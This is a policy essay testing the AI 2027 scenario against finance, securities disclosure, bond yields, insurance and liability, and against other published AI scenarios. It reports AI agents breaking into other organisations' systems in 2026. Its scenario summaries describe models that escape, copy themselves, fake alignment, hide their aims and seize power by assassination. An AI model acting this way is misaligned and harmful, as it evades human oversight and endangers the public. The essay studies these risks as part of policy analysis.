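| Value of a leading developer | $1 trillion by early 2026 | About $1.5 trillion at the November 2026 offering price (Anthropic) |
| Stock market, 2026 | Up 30% over the year | Nasdaq up about 24% by mid-September, then a fall |

Valuations probably rose a few months later than in the scenario. In June 2026 OpenAI was considering delaying its IPO until 2027 to hold out for a $1 trillion valuation, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026).

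The scenario's stock boom looked accurate until the autumn. Mint's *US market crash* gives the Nasdaq Composite's low on 14 September as 28,867, which was still about 24% above its level at the end of 2025. Stan (2026) notes in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that US indexes had fallen to seven-month lows by 19 November.

### What a funder can refuse

The four big technology companies can pay for much of their building from profits on advertising, shopping and software, so outsiders have limited power over them. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such older business. In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $115 billion more than it took in through 2029.

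Debt pays for a growing share of data-centre construction. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture for a $27 billion data-centre campus in Louisiana, financed mostly with borrowed money. Two months later the *Financial Times* reported that Blue Owl would not fund a $10 billion site in Michigan that Oracle planned to use for OpenAI. Oracle replied that the site's developer had chosen a different investor. No financier steps back from a frontier project in *AI 2027*, as Blue Owl did here. But one refusal has little effect while other investors are waiting.

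Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 was a much larger test. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls the sum a record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The shares opened at $111.50, valuing Anthropic at about $2 trillion, and closed the first day at just over $97.

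Another $26 billion came from a private sale of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). These companies supply the chips and computing that AI developers buy, so some of the money will return to them as orders. A supplier that owns shares in its customer has a reason to keep funding it, but if demand fails, it loses money on both the shares and the orders.

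Anthropic still depends on investors after the offering. It has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, and the $107 billion it raised in total would cover about 12% of them. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025. Without further growth, its revenue would take about 20 years to match the commitments, so Anthropic needs to keep growing very fast or find lenders. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC that he hoped to borrow at some point, once rating agencies consider the company a safe borrower.

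OpenAI had more trouble raising money. In September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it had cut its targets to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Its business was doing well at the time, with annualised revenue up 70% in the third quarter, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*.

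A lower valuation alone does little to slow a developer. To raise $30 billion, OpenAI would have to sell about 2.1% of the company at a $1.4 trillion valuation, or 2.4% at $1.25 trillion. Its existing owners would hardly notice the difference, and the money would buy the same number of chips. Investors slow a developer only when they won't buy shares at any price its owners can accept. The cut from $30 billion to $20 billion is more serious, because it leaves OpenAI with $10 billion less to spend.

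A real refusal by investors would affect the scenario's dates by reducing OpenBrain's compute, which grows about 3.4-fold a year in Dean's supplement. If investors withdrew and the company could buy only half as many new chips, its compute would grow 2.2-fold, leaving it with about 65% of what it had planned for the end of the year. This shortfall is close to the chip shortage worked out earlier, which could add about five months between Agent-3 and superintelligence. The refusal would have to come by early 2026, when investors in *AI 2027* are most eager.

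### What a listed company has to disclose

*AI 2027* describes the stock market's rise in 2026 as "led by OpenBrain, Nvidia" and others. This makes sense only if OpenBrain is publicly traded, but the narrative never shows it going public. A stock market listing would have made it harder for OpenBrain to keep the secrets that the plot depends on.

Since December 2023, a company listed in the United States has had to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. China's theft of Agent-2 in February 2027 would surely qualify. The attorney general can delay the report for national security, but normally by no more than 120 days in total. Unless the Securities and Exchange Commission allowed more time, investors would learn of the theft by about the end of June, more than three months before the October leak. Neither California's law nor the EU's would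 require a report of that theft.

OpenBrain's annual report would be due around the beginning of March, weeks after the theft. Companies usually warn in these reports about what could go wrong. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company for warning of possible security problems without mentioning one it had already found. The company later settled for $350 million. If OpenBrain warned that thieves might steal its models without disclosing that they had just stolen its best one, its shareholders would have a similar case.

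These duties have limits. American securities law doesn't require a company to announce every important fact immediately, so OpenBrain could say nothing about Agent-2's abilities as long as its other statements weren't misleading. The notice of the theft could also be short and vague, but it would still give Congress, allied governments and reporters a reason to ask in early summer what the Chinese had taken.

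### What share prices reward

OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in 2026 when their agents broke into other organisations' systems and OpenAI paused training, so there was no share price to show how investors judged the two companies. The closest measure came on Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down and other AI executives supported him.

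*AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026) reports that Nvidia closed down 3.3%, AMD 4%, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk about 5%. Intel fell 6% and SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, fell 11%, according to *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). But Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, Roytburg (2026) attributes the split to investors separating companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it.

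Other news also moved prices that day. Investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week, according to Mint. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also just ruled out a share offering in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). His statement probably explains much of SoftBank's fall. The difference in how chip makers' and their customers' share prices moved is better evidence about the slowdown itself, because a rate rise would tend to hurt both.

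Investors seem to have treated a slowdown as a loss for suppliers and a possible saving for the companies that pay them. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the *Los Angeles Times* that he expected no material slowdown, and analysts noted that developers could keep selling their existing models during a pause. OpenBrain might likewise save money by pausing Agent-4, since it would still earn revenue from Agent-3-mini. It's therefore hard to say whether a fall in share prices after the October leak would push the Oversight Committee to stop or to carry on to reassure the market.

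Anthropic's listing is a mildly encouraging sign that investors will tolerate caution. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the first day of trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure". Investors knew he had called for a slowdown two months earlier, and they still paid 17% more than the offering price. But they haven't yet seen a competitor take Anthropic's customers while it waits.

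### Interest rates as a forecast

Bond traders have money at stake on claims about the future similar to the dates in AI scenarios. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI, defined as AI with at least as profound an effect as the industrial revolution.

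The argument begins with saving. People save so that they can spend more later. Someone who expects to be far richer in twenty years has less reason to save and more reason to borrow now. Someone who expects to be dead in twenty years also has no reason to save. In both cases lenders become scarcer, and borrowers have to offer them a higher rate. A simple version of the standard formula is

r = ρ + γg + δ

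The real interest rate is r = ρ + γg + δ, where ρ measures people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the annual chance that everyone dies. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues assume that AI with goals matching human values would raise growth above 30% a year. At 30% growth, with the other values unchanged, the rate would be 31%. If growth stays at 2% but the annual chance that everyone dies is 10%, the rate is 13%.

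Share prices are a less useful guide. Rapid growth would raise companies' profits, but the higher interest rate would make those future profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worth nothing. Together, these effects can either raise or lower share prices.

In the forum post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on bonds lasting 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

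The method can also test a date like the one in *AI 2027*. A bond that repays its owner in ten years is worth nothing to someone who will be dead by then, and almost nothing to someone who will already have everything. The scenario's two endings come close to those two cases. An investor who sees a 50% chance of either ending within ten years should therefore pay only half the usual price for the bond, which raises its annual yield by about seven percentage points. At the end of 2025, ten-year US government bonds protected against inflation yielded only about 2%. Even if the yield would otherwise have been zero, that is consistent with at most an 18% chance of either ending within ten years. If Chow and colleagues' reasoning is right, bond investors didn't share Kokotajlo's median of about 2030.

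### Testing the argument

Chow and colleagues found that countries and periods with higher expected growth tend to have higher real rates. They used inflation-protected bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, together with surveys of inflation forecasts covering 89 countries. Their data cover ordinary growth rates, so applying the result to growth of 30% a year is a very large extrapolation.

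Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested whether news about AI moves bond yields. Their July 2026 version compares US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell after the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall came mostly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier. Under Chow and colleagues' argument, news that AI is advancing faster should instead raise yields.

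Andrews and Farboodi checked that the result did not depend on any one, two or three releases. They also compared the releases with other dates, such as Federal Reserve meetings and government bond auctions. The size of the effect is one reason for caution. Thirty falls of a tenth of a percentage point add up to three points, but the ten-year real yield was about 1.5% in November 2022 and about 2% at the end of 2025. Either other news pushed yields up by more than three points over the same period, or the estimate is too large.

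Taken literally, the standard model implies that a typical release made investors more pessimistic about growth, by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or else reduced the annual chance of extinction or extreme abundance by about 0.1 points. Neither is an obvious reaction to a better AI model, and economists have proposed other explanations:

- Caleb Maresca of New York University argues that AI could make the people who own shares much richer while workers lose income, and the workers then save more for safety. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls nearly to zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).
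- Ricardo Caballero points to wealthy households, which save a large share of what they earn. If they receive most of the gains from AI, they will want more safe bonds.
- Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron think good news about AI makes the US government more likely to pay its debts comfortably, which makes its bonds safer. They set out the idea in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

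*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall around the release of closed models, which only their makers can run, but rise around the release of open ones, which anybody can download. That would fit Maresca's explanation if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, though it doesn't rule out the other explanations.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) describes a more basic objection: economic growth is "not really one thing", because it can bring new products as well as more of the old ones. If the future offers treatments or experiences that nobody can buy today, even people who expect to be rich have a reason to save for them.

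Low rates are therefore weaker evidence against a near date than the first calculation suggests. If Maresca is right, real rates could stay low until transformative AI arrived, and the bond market would give no warning. Andrews and Farboodi show that AI releases probably matter to bond investors, but they can't show which future those investors expect.

The bond market's scepticism about *AI 2027* also helps keep down the cost of the compute that the scenario needs. In *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, PIMCO, a large bond investor, expects that AI may keep interest rates lower over the next several years, which would make data centres cheaper to finance. If lenders believed the dates in *AI 2027* and demanded seven percentage points more in interest, a $27 billion loan would cost almost $1.9 billion more a year.

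### A scenario that markets drive

On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with the investor Alap Shah. It is written as a financial memo from June 2028, and its opening calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", as quoted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. In the scenario, the economy collapses because AI works as well as its supporters hope, without anyone losing control of it.

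In the scenario, AI agents replace many office workers, who then spend less. Companies with falling sales cut costs by buying more AI, which puts more people out of work. Askwho Casts AI, which produced an audio version, describes this loop as self-reinforcing. The losses then spread through finance. Software companies can't repay their loans, which hurts the private funds and insurers that lent to them, and well-paid homeowners who have lost their jobs put the mortgage market at risk. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from a 2026 peak of around 8,000, according to Baseline Crypto's *Is the global intelligence crisis a crypto opportunity*.

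Share prices fell in the days after the scenario's publication. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Investors had already had several waves of worry about AI, so the fall can't be attributed to the scenario alone. But within a few days, a dated scenario had affected the actors it described.

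Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal, covered in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The firm observed that job postings for software engineers were rising and that new technologies usually spread slowly at first. It also argued that automating so much work would push up the price of compute until people were cheaper for some tasks. In its view, the crisis would happen only if AI replaced nearly all labour while governments did nothing and the profits financed little new investment.

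Citadel's point about governments is strong, because Congress sent money to households within weeks in 2020. Its argument about compute is weaker over several years. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given AI ability falls about 50-fold a year, so a task that is too expensive to automate one year may be affordable the next. Citadel's objections make a crash on Citrini's schedule unlikely, but they don't show that office workers will keep their incomes.

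Finance has a much larger role in this essay than in *AI 2027*, since loan defaults turn a problem for software companies into a national crisis, but the crisis still doesn't slow the AI. The large technology companies keep building data centres while the rest of the market falls, because their customers want AI more than ever when they need to save on wages. In November 2026, by contrast, real investors began to doubt whether the enormous spending and growing debts would ever pay off. A crash that began with those doubts would be much more likely to stop the construction.

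### Brake or accelerator

Up to December 2026, finance sped up AI development. The four big technology companies planned to spend $315 billion more on capital investment in 2026 than in 2025, an increase equal to 43% of their 2026 budget. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in a week when American share indexes were at seven-month lows. OpenAI's reduced fundraising is the clearest sign of finance slowing development, but the company was still seeking $20 billion.

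If AI shares keep falling, the slowdown in AI development could become serious in 2027, and its effect on the race would depend on which company ran out of money first. Cautious investors usually keep funding the strongest company and drop the others, which would leave OpenBrain further ahead of its American rivals. A Wall Street crash would also help DeepCent catch up, because it relies on the Chinese state for funding. The White House would then have a reason to replace the lost investment by enlarging OpenBrain's Pentagon contract.

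## Insurers and liability

*AI 2027* has no insurers, and nobody in it claims damages from OpenBrain. It does not cover who would compensate the victims if an amateur used Agent-3-mini to make a biological weapon, or who would agree to insure OpenBrain for releasing the model.

A lack of insurance can stop a business from operating. Most large oil ports turn away tankers that lack cover against spills and collisions. In 2012 American and European sanctions cut ships carrying Iranian oil off from that cover, and Iran's exports fell steeply. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives this example. The ports mattered as much as the insurers, because an uninsured ship had nowhere to unload. OpenBrain, by contrast, can run Agent-4 in its own data centres without having to prove to anyone that it is insured.

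### From a lawsuit to a safety rule

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. Under negligence, the usual American rule, a victim must prove that the company took too little care. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. A company that may have to pay buys insurance, which puts the insurer's money at risk too. The insurer can then charge more for risky conduct, inspect the customer's work, require safety measures or audits as a condition of cover, or refuse to insure. American fire insurers founded the body that writes the country's model fire codes, and car insurers pay for crash tests.

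Insurance can also make a company careless, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) therefore counts insurance as regulation only where the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness its cover encourages. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund this research.

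### Where the chain breaks

Liability and insurance can fail to make a developer take worthwhile precautions when the possible harm is larger than anyone can pay for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and a safety measure costing $300 million a year would halve that chance. The measure prevents $500 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth buying. But a developer with only $20 billion to lose saves just $100 million a year by adopting it, and so won't. If the law makes the developer carry another $20 billion of insurance, priced according to the risk, the saving rises to $200 million, which is still less than the measure costs. Trout estimates that $20 billion is about the most insurance one company can buy from commercial insurers.

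Insurers also rely on accidents happening separately. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. A fault in a model that thousands of businesses use could produce thousands of claims at once.

To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often losses happen and how large they are. AI losses so far range from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's false promise cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Cyber insurers also lacked good data on losses for years because companies kept break-ins quiet, as a post from the Institute for Law & AI explains. Missing data need not prevent cover, though. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* points out that a US government programme makes insurers estimate each year what they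 would lose in terrorist attacks that have never happened, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Such an exercise estimates how much an attack would cost but not how likely it is, so insurers would still have to guess how often AI losses will happen.

Developers can avoid outside insurers. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurance companies owned by the business they insure. A captive sets money aside for claims, but no outsider inspects the developer or refuses to cover it. OpenAI's standard terms also limit most claims by a business customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months. Those terms can't bind people who never agreed to them, such as the victims of a biological attack.

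In the race ending, nobody is left to sue. Even in a smaller disaster, an insurer whose coverage is capped at $20 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $20 billion or $20 trillion. One remedy is to make developers pay heavily for the smaller accidents that precede a catastrophe. In *Foom Liability*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposes extra damages when an AI system that causes harm has also shown warning signs, such as fighting its owners for control or stealing other people's property. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes strict liability for events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe as well as for those that did.

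### The nuclear comparison

The United States has required nuclear power companies to carry accident insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the federal rules on the eCFR website list the current amounts.

| Layer of cover | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Private insurers | $500 million |
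| Shared charge | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | About $7.9 million per reactor, $750 million in total |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

The fixed layers add up to a little over $16 billion. The shared charge would take more than six years to collect in full, because the rules limit it to $24.7 million per reactor a year. Site insurance costs an average of $1.5 million a year, or 0.3% of the sum it covers. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers were already paying people's living expenses when the governor recommended that pregnant women and young families leave. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

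The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the shared charge as industry self-insurance. It differs from a captive insurer because each reactor owner pays for the others' accidents and so has a reason to care how the others run their reactors. If OpenBrain and its five main American rivals split a $15 billion charge equally, an accident at OpenBrain would cost each rival $2.5 billion. The rivals would then have a financial reason to ask what OpenBrain was running and to push for a right to inspect it.

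Two features of the nuclear system make it less reassuring as a model for AI. First, Congress capped the industry's liability to encourage investment, so a similar law could speed up AI development. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that a cap on what a company owes does not limit the harm an accident can do. Second, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke the licence of an owner without enough cover, so an owner that insurers refuse to cover can lose its licence. No American regulator can do the same to an AI developer for lack of insurance.

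CSIS has a different objection to the comparison, which is that reactors are few and stand in known places, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. This is a good objection to copying the scheme for hiring software or medical chatbots, but it is weaker for Agent-4, which one company runs in a limited number of data centres.

### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Late in 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from business policies, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkley's wording would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet.

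The Insurance Services Office, which drafts the policy language that most American insurers use, introduced standard AI exclusions in January 2026. Its form CG 40 47 excludes injuries, property damage and advertising claims caused by generative AI from general liability policies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* A narrower form, CG 40 48, keeps cover for physical harm. State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, according to a report by The Information summarised in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed for such exclusions, though some, like AIG, may only want the option of using them.

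New products are replacing part of this cover. AIUC insures companies whose AI agents pass its safety standard, which requires outside testing every quarter. This is the clearest case of an insurer attaching safety conditions to AI, but the sums insured are small compared with what a frontier developer could owe.

| Cover or cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Armilla AI's maximum cover per customer | $25 million |
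| AIUC's maximum cover per customer | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover for new AI risks | About $300 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Fixed cover for one US nuclear accident | Over $16 billion |

Erin Kenneally, a cyber-insurance specialist, thinks insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Her company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the gap she describes. CSIS fears that the exclusions will slow American businesses' use of AI. Its report recommends independent verifiers, which the report's sponsor, Fathom, promotes. The insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries are exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies pay some AI claims.

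Even if CSIS is right, the exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI, and Agent-2 and Agent-4 have no outside customers whose insurers could object.

The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 changed insurance less than one might expect. The Insurance Services Office confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. OpenAI admitted eleven days later that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so its disclosure can't have prompted the drafting. In late August, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions, though some were discussing exclusions for a single AI failure that hits many customers at once.

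*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), published in December by the London law firm Stewarts, examines who would pay after such an attack. It concludes that a victim's cyber policy may well cover its losses, because typical wordings apply to unauthorised access whether a person or software is responsible. The developer would have more trouble claiming on its own policies, which generally require a defined system failure or a wrongful act. An insurer that has paid a victim can usually sue whoever was at fault to recover the money. Insurers could therefore become new, well-funded opponents of developers in court, but only after a large attack had already caused harm.

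### Whether liability could matter before Agent-4

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, explains why the group doubts that liability would help. The essay asks people with a policy proposal to write a plausible story in which it improves the outcome. It tests liability against OpenBrain's choice in *AI 2027* between running Agent-4, which may be misaligned, and losing its lead to DeepCent, and asks, "Where is liability in this picture?"

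At that point, insurance and liability would hardly constrain OpenBrain. If an insurer saw a 10% chance of having to pay out $20 billion within a year, a fair premium would be $2 billion, or 0.2% of what OpenBrain was worth in early 2026, and the company would pay it. The White House could also remove the threat of damages, since a 1958 law lets the government promise to cover defence contractors' unusually hazardous risks.

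The essay concedes that liability might have prevented some risky releases earlier, and that it could help against malicious use or as one part of a larger package. Trout's 2025 article makes a much stronger claim about the earlier period, and that claim doesn't depend on the fear of bankruptcy. Trout thought then that a sudden $20 billion liability could ruin several AI start-ups, possibly including Anthropic, which has since raised more than five times that sum in one week. But he already doubted that OpenAI or xAI would behave differently if they had to keep $20 billion in reserve.

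Trout argues that competition makes developers neglect rare catastrophes. A company can win customers by stopping its chatbot from inventing facts, but it gains little from preventing an unlikely disaster, and its rivals benefit from its safety research for free. An insurer that covered all the leading developers would lose money from an accident at any of them, so it would have a reason to pay for shared research, monitor every company and lobby for stricter rules. Trout wants compulsory cover for catastrophes only, a ban on pure captives (insurers that cover only the company that owns them), and one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. He doesn't expect the market to create such an insurer without a law.

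Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, academic critics whose work CSIS discusses, found that cyber insurers competed on price and did little to improve their customers' security. A single insurer would avoid this competition. But if it were a mutual, the developers it insured would own it, and they might prefer light scrutiny.

For Trout's plan to change *AI 2027*, Congress would have to pass it before OpenBrain finishes Agent-2 in January 2027. The insurance would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, and a regulator would need the power to stop an uninsured developer. Inspectors could then learn that Agent-2 can escape and copy itself, and the insurer could refuse to cover a more capable successor until OpenBrain fixed the problem. No such law existed in early December 2026, so the AI Futures Project is right on the scenario's own dates.

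AI 2027's omission of insurers is harder to defend if superintelligence arrives later than the scenario assumes. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, but insurance law can move faster. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which set liability and insurance rules for nuclear power, in the same year that the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened, before insurers had any claims history. If superintelligence arrives in 2030 or later, a similar law for AI could already be in force. Trout expects the measures that prevent ordinary catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction too. With such a law in place, his argument would depend mostly on whether smaller accidents give warning of the largest one. Agent-4, the scenario's misaligned AI, is a hard case for that view, because it hides its aims and has strong reason to avoid a small accident that would expose them.

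Another difficulty is that American insurers have no power over DeepCent, which is Chinese. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, said Hanson's liability rule might help if governments enforced it worldwide.

Insurance might have changed the choice OpenBrain faces in October, although the AI Futures Project assumes it could not have. DeepCent is so close behind partly because China stole Agent-2 in February. Price-Anderson covers some accidents that result from theft or sabotage, and a similar AI law could make OpenBrain pay for harm done with a stolen model. Its insurer would then want much better security before the theft. If that security held, OpenBrain would have a longer lead in October and could pause Agent-4 with less risk of falling behind. It might not hold, since Chinese spies already work inside the company and cyber insurers have a poor record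 of improving security even against ordinary criminals.

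## Scenarios that give these actors a part

A dated scenario that includes more actors can roughly test how much the omissions in *AI 2027* matter. If a writer kept the technology the same and let one more institution make a decision, any change in the ending would come from that institution. Published scenarios are a less clean test because their writers change the technology as well as the actors.

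*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, posted on the forum LessWrong within days of *AI 2027*, comes closest to a fair comparison. Its author accepts most of *AI 2027*'s technical assumptions and describes the differences as mainly political. The author presents the timeline as a possible alternative, not as the most likely outcome.

### A trade war, a crash and an invasion

The story departs from *AI 2027* in mid-2025, when an escalating trade war sends OpenBrain's shares down sharply. To reassure investors, the company releases its next model months early, although the model is less aligned than regulators expect. A deal to buy billions' worth of data centres falls through. By the end of the year, people are talking about a second Great Depression, and most AI companies have closed or are in serious trouble.

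The crash ruins OpenBrain's competitors but doesn't put OpenBrain behind schedule. OpenBrain still quadruples its compute that year, more than the 3.4-fold growth Dean forecast.

The decisive events come in 2026. China is short of compute and invades Taiwan late in the year. The United States stays out of the war, and engineers at TSMC destroy their own factory to keep China from taking it. America loses most of its supply of Taiwanese chips, and replacing the factory will take more than four years. OpenBrain, by now almost a monopoly, makes do with the chips it has. With chips scarce and much of the public hostile to AI, the president issues an executive order that limits the percentage of chips OpenBrain can use for itself.

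Early in 2027, DeepCent has a model called A1 that triples the speed of its research. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 does the same for OpenBrain at about that time and leads to Agent-4 by September. A1 leads to a plateau instead. At the end of the year, humans are still in control, though Taiwan is "already a memory". An AI winter is approaching, and campaigners hope to persuade two world leaders to limit new chip factories.

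The American president starts the divergence with the trade war. China's leaders and the Taiwanese engineers are responsible for the destruction of TSMC's factory, which changes the ending.

On *AI 2027*'s own assumptions, however, losing those chips would probably not be enough. If OpenBrain's compute stopped growing at the end of 2026, then by September 2027 it would be about 40% of what Dean's growth rate implies. If algorithmic progress fell in proportion to compute, and OpenBrain could still train Agent-4, Agent-4 would speed up that progress 20-fold instead of 50-fold. The executive order would reduce the speedup further, but OpenBrain would have to lose 94% of its expected compute for the speedup to fall to threefold.

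A technical assumption explains the rest of the slowdown. Thousands of copies of A1 think so much alike that they are worth only about ten very fast colleagues. *AI 2027* expects far more from the copies of Agent-4. The timeline therefore changes a crucial part of the technology as well as the politics. One commenter thought that 2027 would depend on whether developers could build reliable agents, which is also a technical question.

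The scenario still includes only some of these actors. Congress holds heated sessions after DeepCent releases A1 but passes nothing. No judge appears, although OpenBrain would have an obvious reason to challenge an order about its own chips. Courts can act quickly, and Anthropic won an injunction 17 days after suing in 2026. A court could have the chips returned, but it couldn't rebuild TSMC's factory.

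The story describes investors as "almost universally bearish" in late 2025, but real spending on data centres was growing fast at that time.

### Five scenarios with two endings each

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios by Bengüsu Özcan, Daan Juijn (who later co-wrote *Europe 2031*), Jakob Graabak and Sam Bogerd. Each scenario splits into two endings, which shows what the writers think would decide the outcome.

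In Plateau, good training data runs short, a trade war causes an American recession, and investors lose interest in AI. In 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run five times larger than any before it. If the run disappoints, AI shares collapse and society gets several calm years to adapt. If it succeeds, a rival publishes a similar model, outsiders remove its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. The American, European and Chinese governments then ban the open publication of large models, about half a year too late.

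Take-off also has two endings, which depend on a technical fact, whether its AI systems are aligned. By 2030 the systems run whole organisations, and most safety researchers believe the systems are aligned. In one ending they broadly serve human welfare. In the other they have been pretending to be aligned, and in 2032 they assassinate dozens of leaders and take over. Governments behave in much the same way before the endings diverge, because they can't tell whether the AI is aligned.

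Institutions do more in Diplomacy. An American testing body persuades FrontierAI to delay its Nova model, then approves a release in September 2027. Weeks later, a copy of Nova escapes to rented servers and steals about $140,000 through scams. A digital forensics nonprofit notices the pattern, and FrontierAI shuts the copies down with help from the US military's Cyber Command. The theft is tiny, but it frightens people enough that the president calls for a pause in new releases. Trout's case for liability depends on small, revealing accidents like this one.

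This happens at about the same time as the leak in *AI 2027*, and institutions don't respond much faster than they do there. Governments hold their emergency summit in early 2028, after the critical window in *AI 2027*'s race ending has closed. They act in time only because the technology advances more slowly. In the less hopeful ending of Diplomacy, FrontierAI's systems don't match specialised scientists until mid-2031.

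The extra years don't guarantee a good result. Washington and Beijing agree in 2029 to stop releasing more capable models but continue developing them in private. In one ending, researchers learn to detect deception, which leads to a treaty that licenses advanced AI. In the other, models stop reasoning in readable words, and foreign safety institutes can't study them because the agreement bans their release. A new president resumes the race in 2031. The ban protects the public from misuse, but it also excludes some of the people who might have solved the problem.

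Big AI is the set's best example of institutions changing an outcome. Investors press the main American open-source developer to keep its best models closed, and the US government then restricts large open models in both endings. In the better ending, Europe is free to train its own, and the European company NimbusAI has a competitive product, so Europeans have an alternative when one of the five big American developers leaves the EU in protest.

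In the worse ending, an American order also stops cloud companies from hosting large training runs for open models, including abroad. The European Commission responds with surprise audits and steeper penalties. Two American firms leave, the other three later start to suspend their services, and Europe has no good replacement. The Commission can therefore use market access as leverage only if Europe can do without the developer's services.

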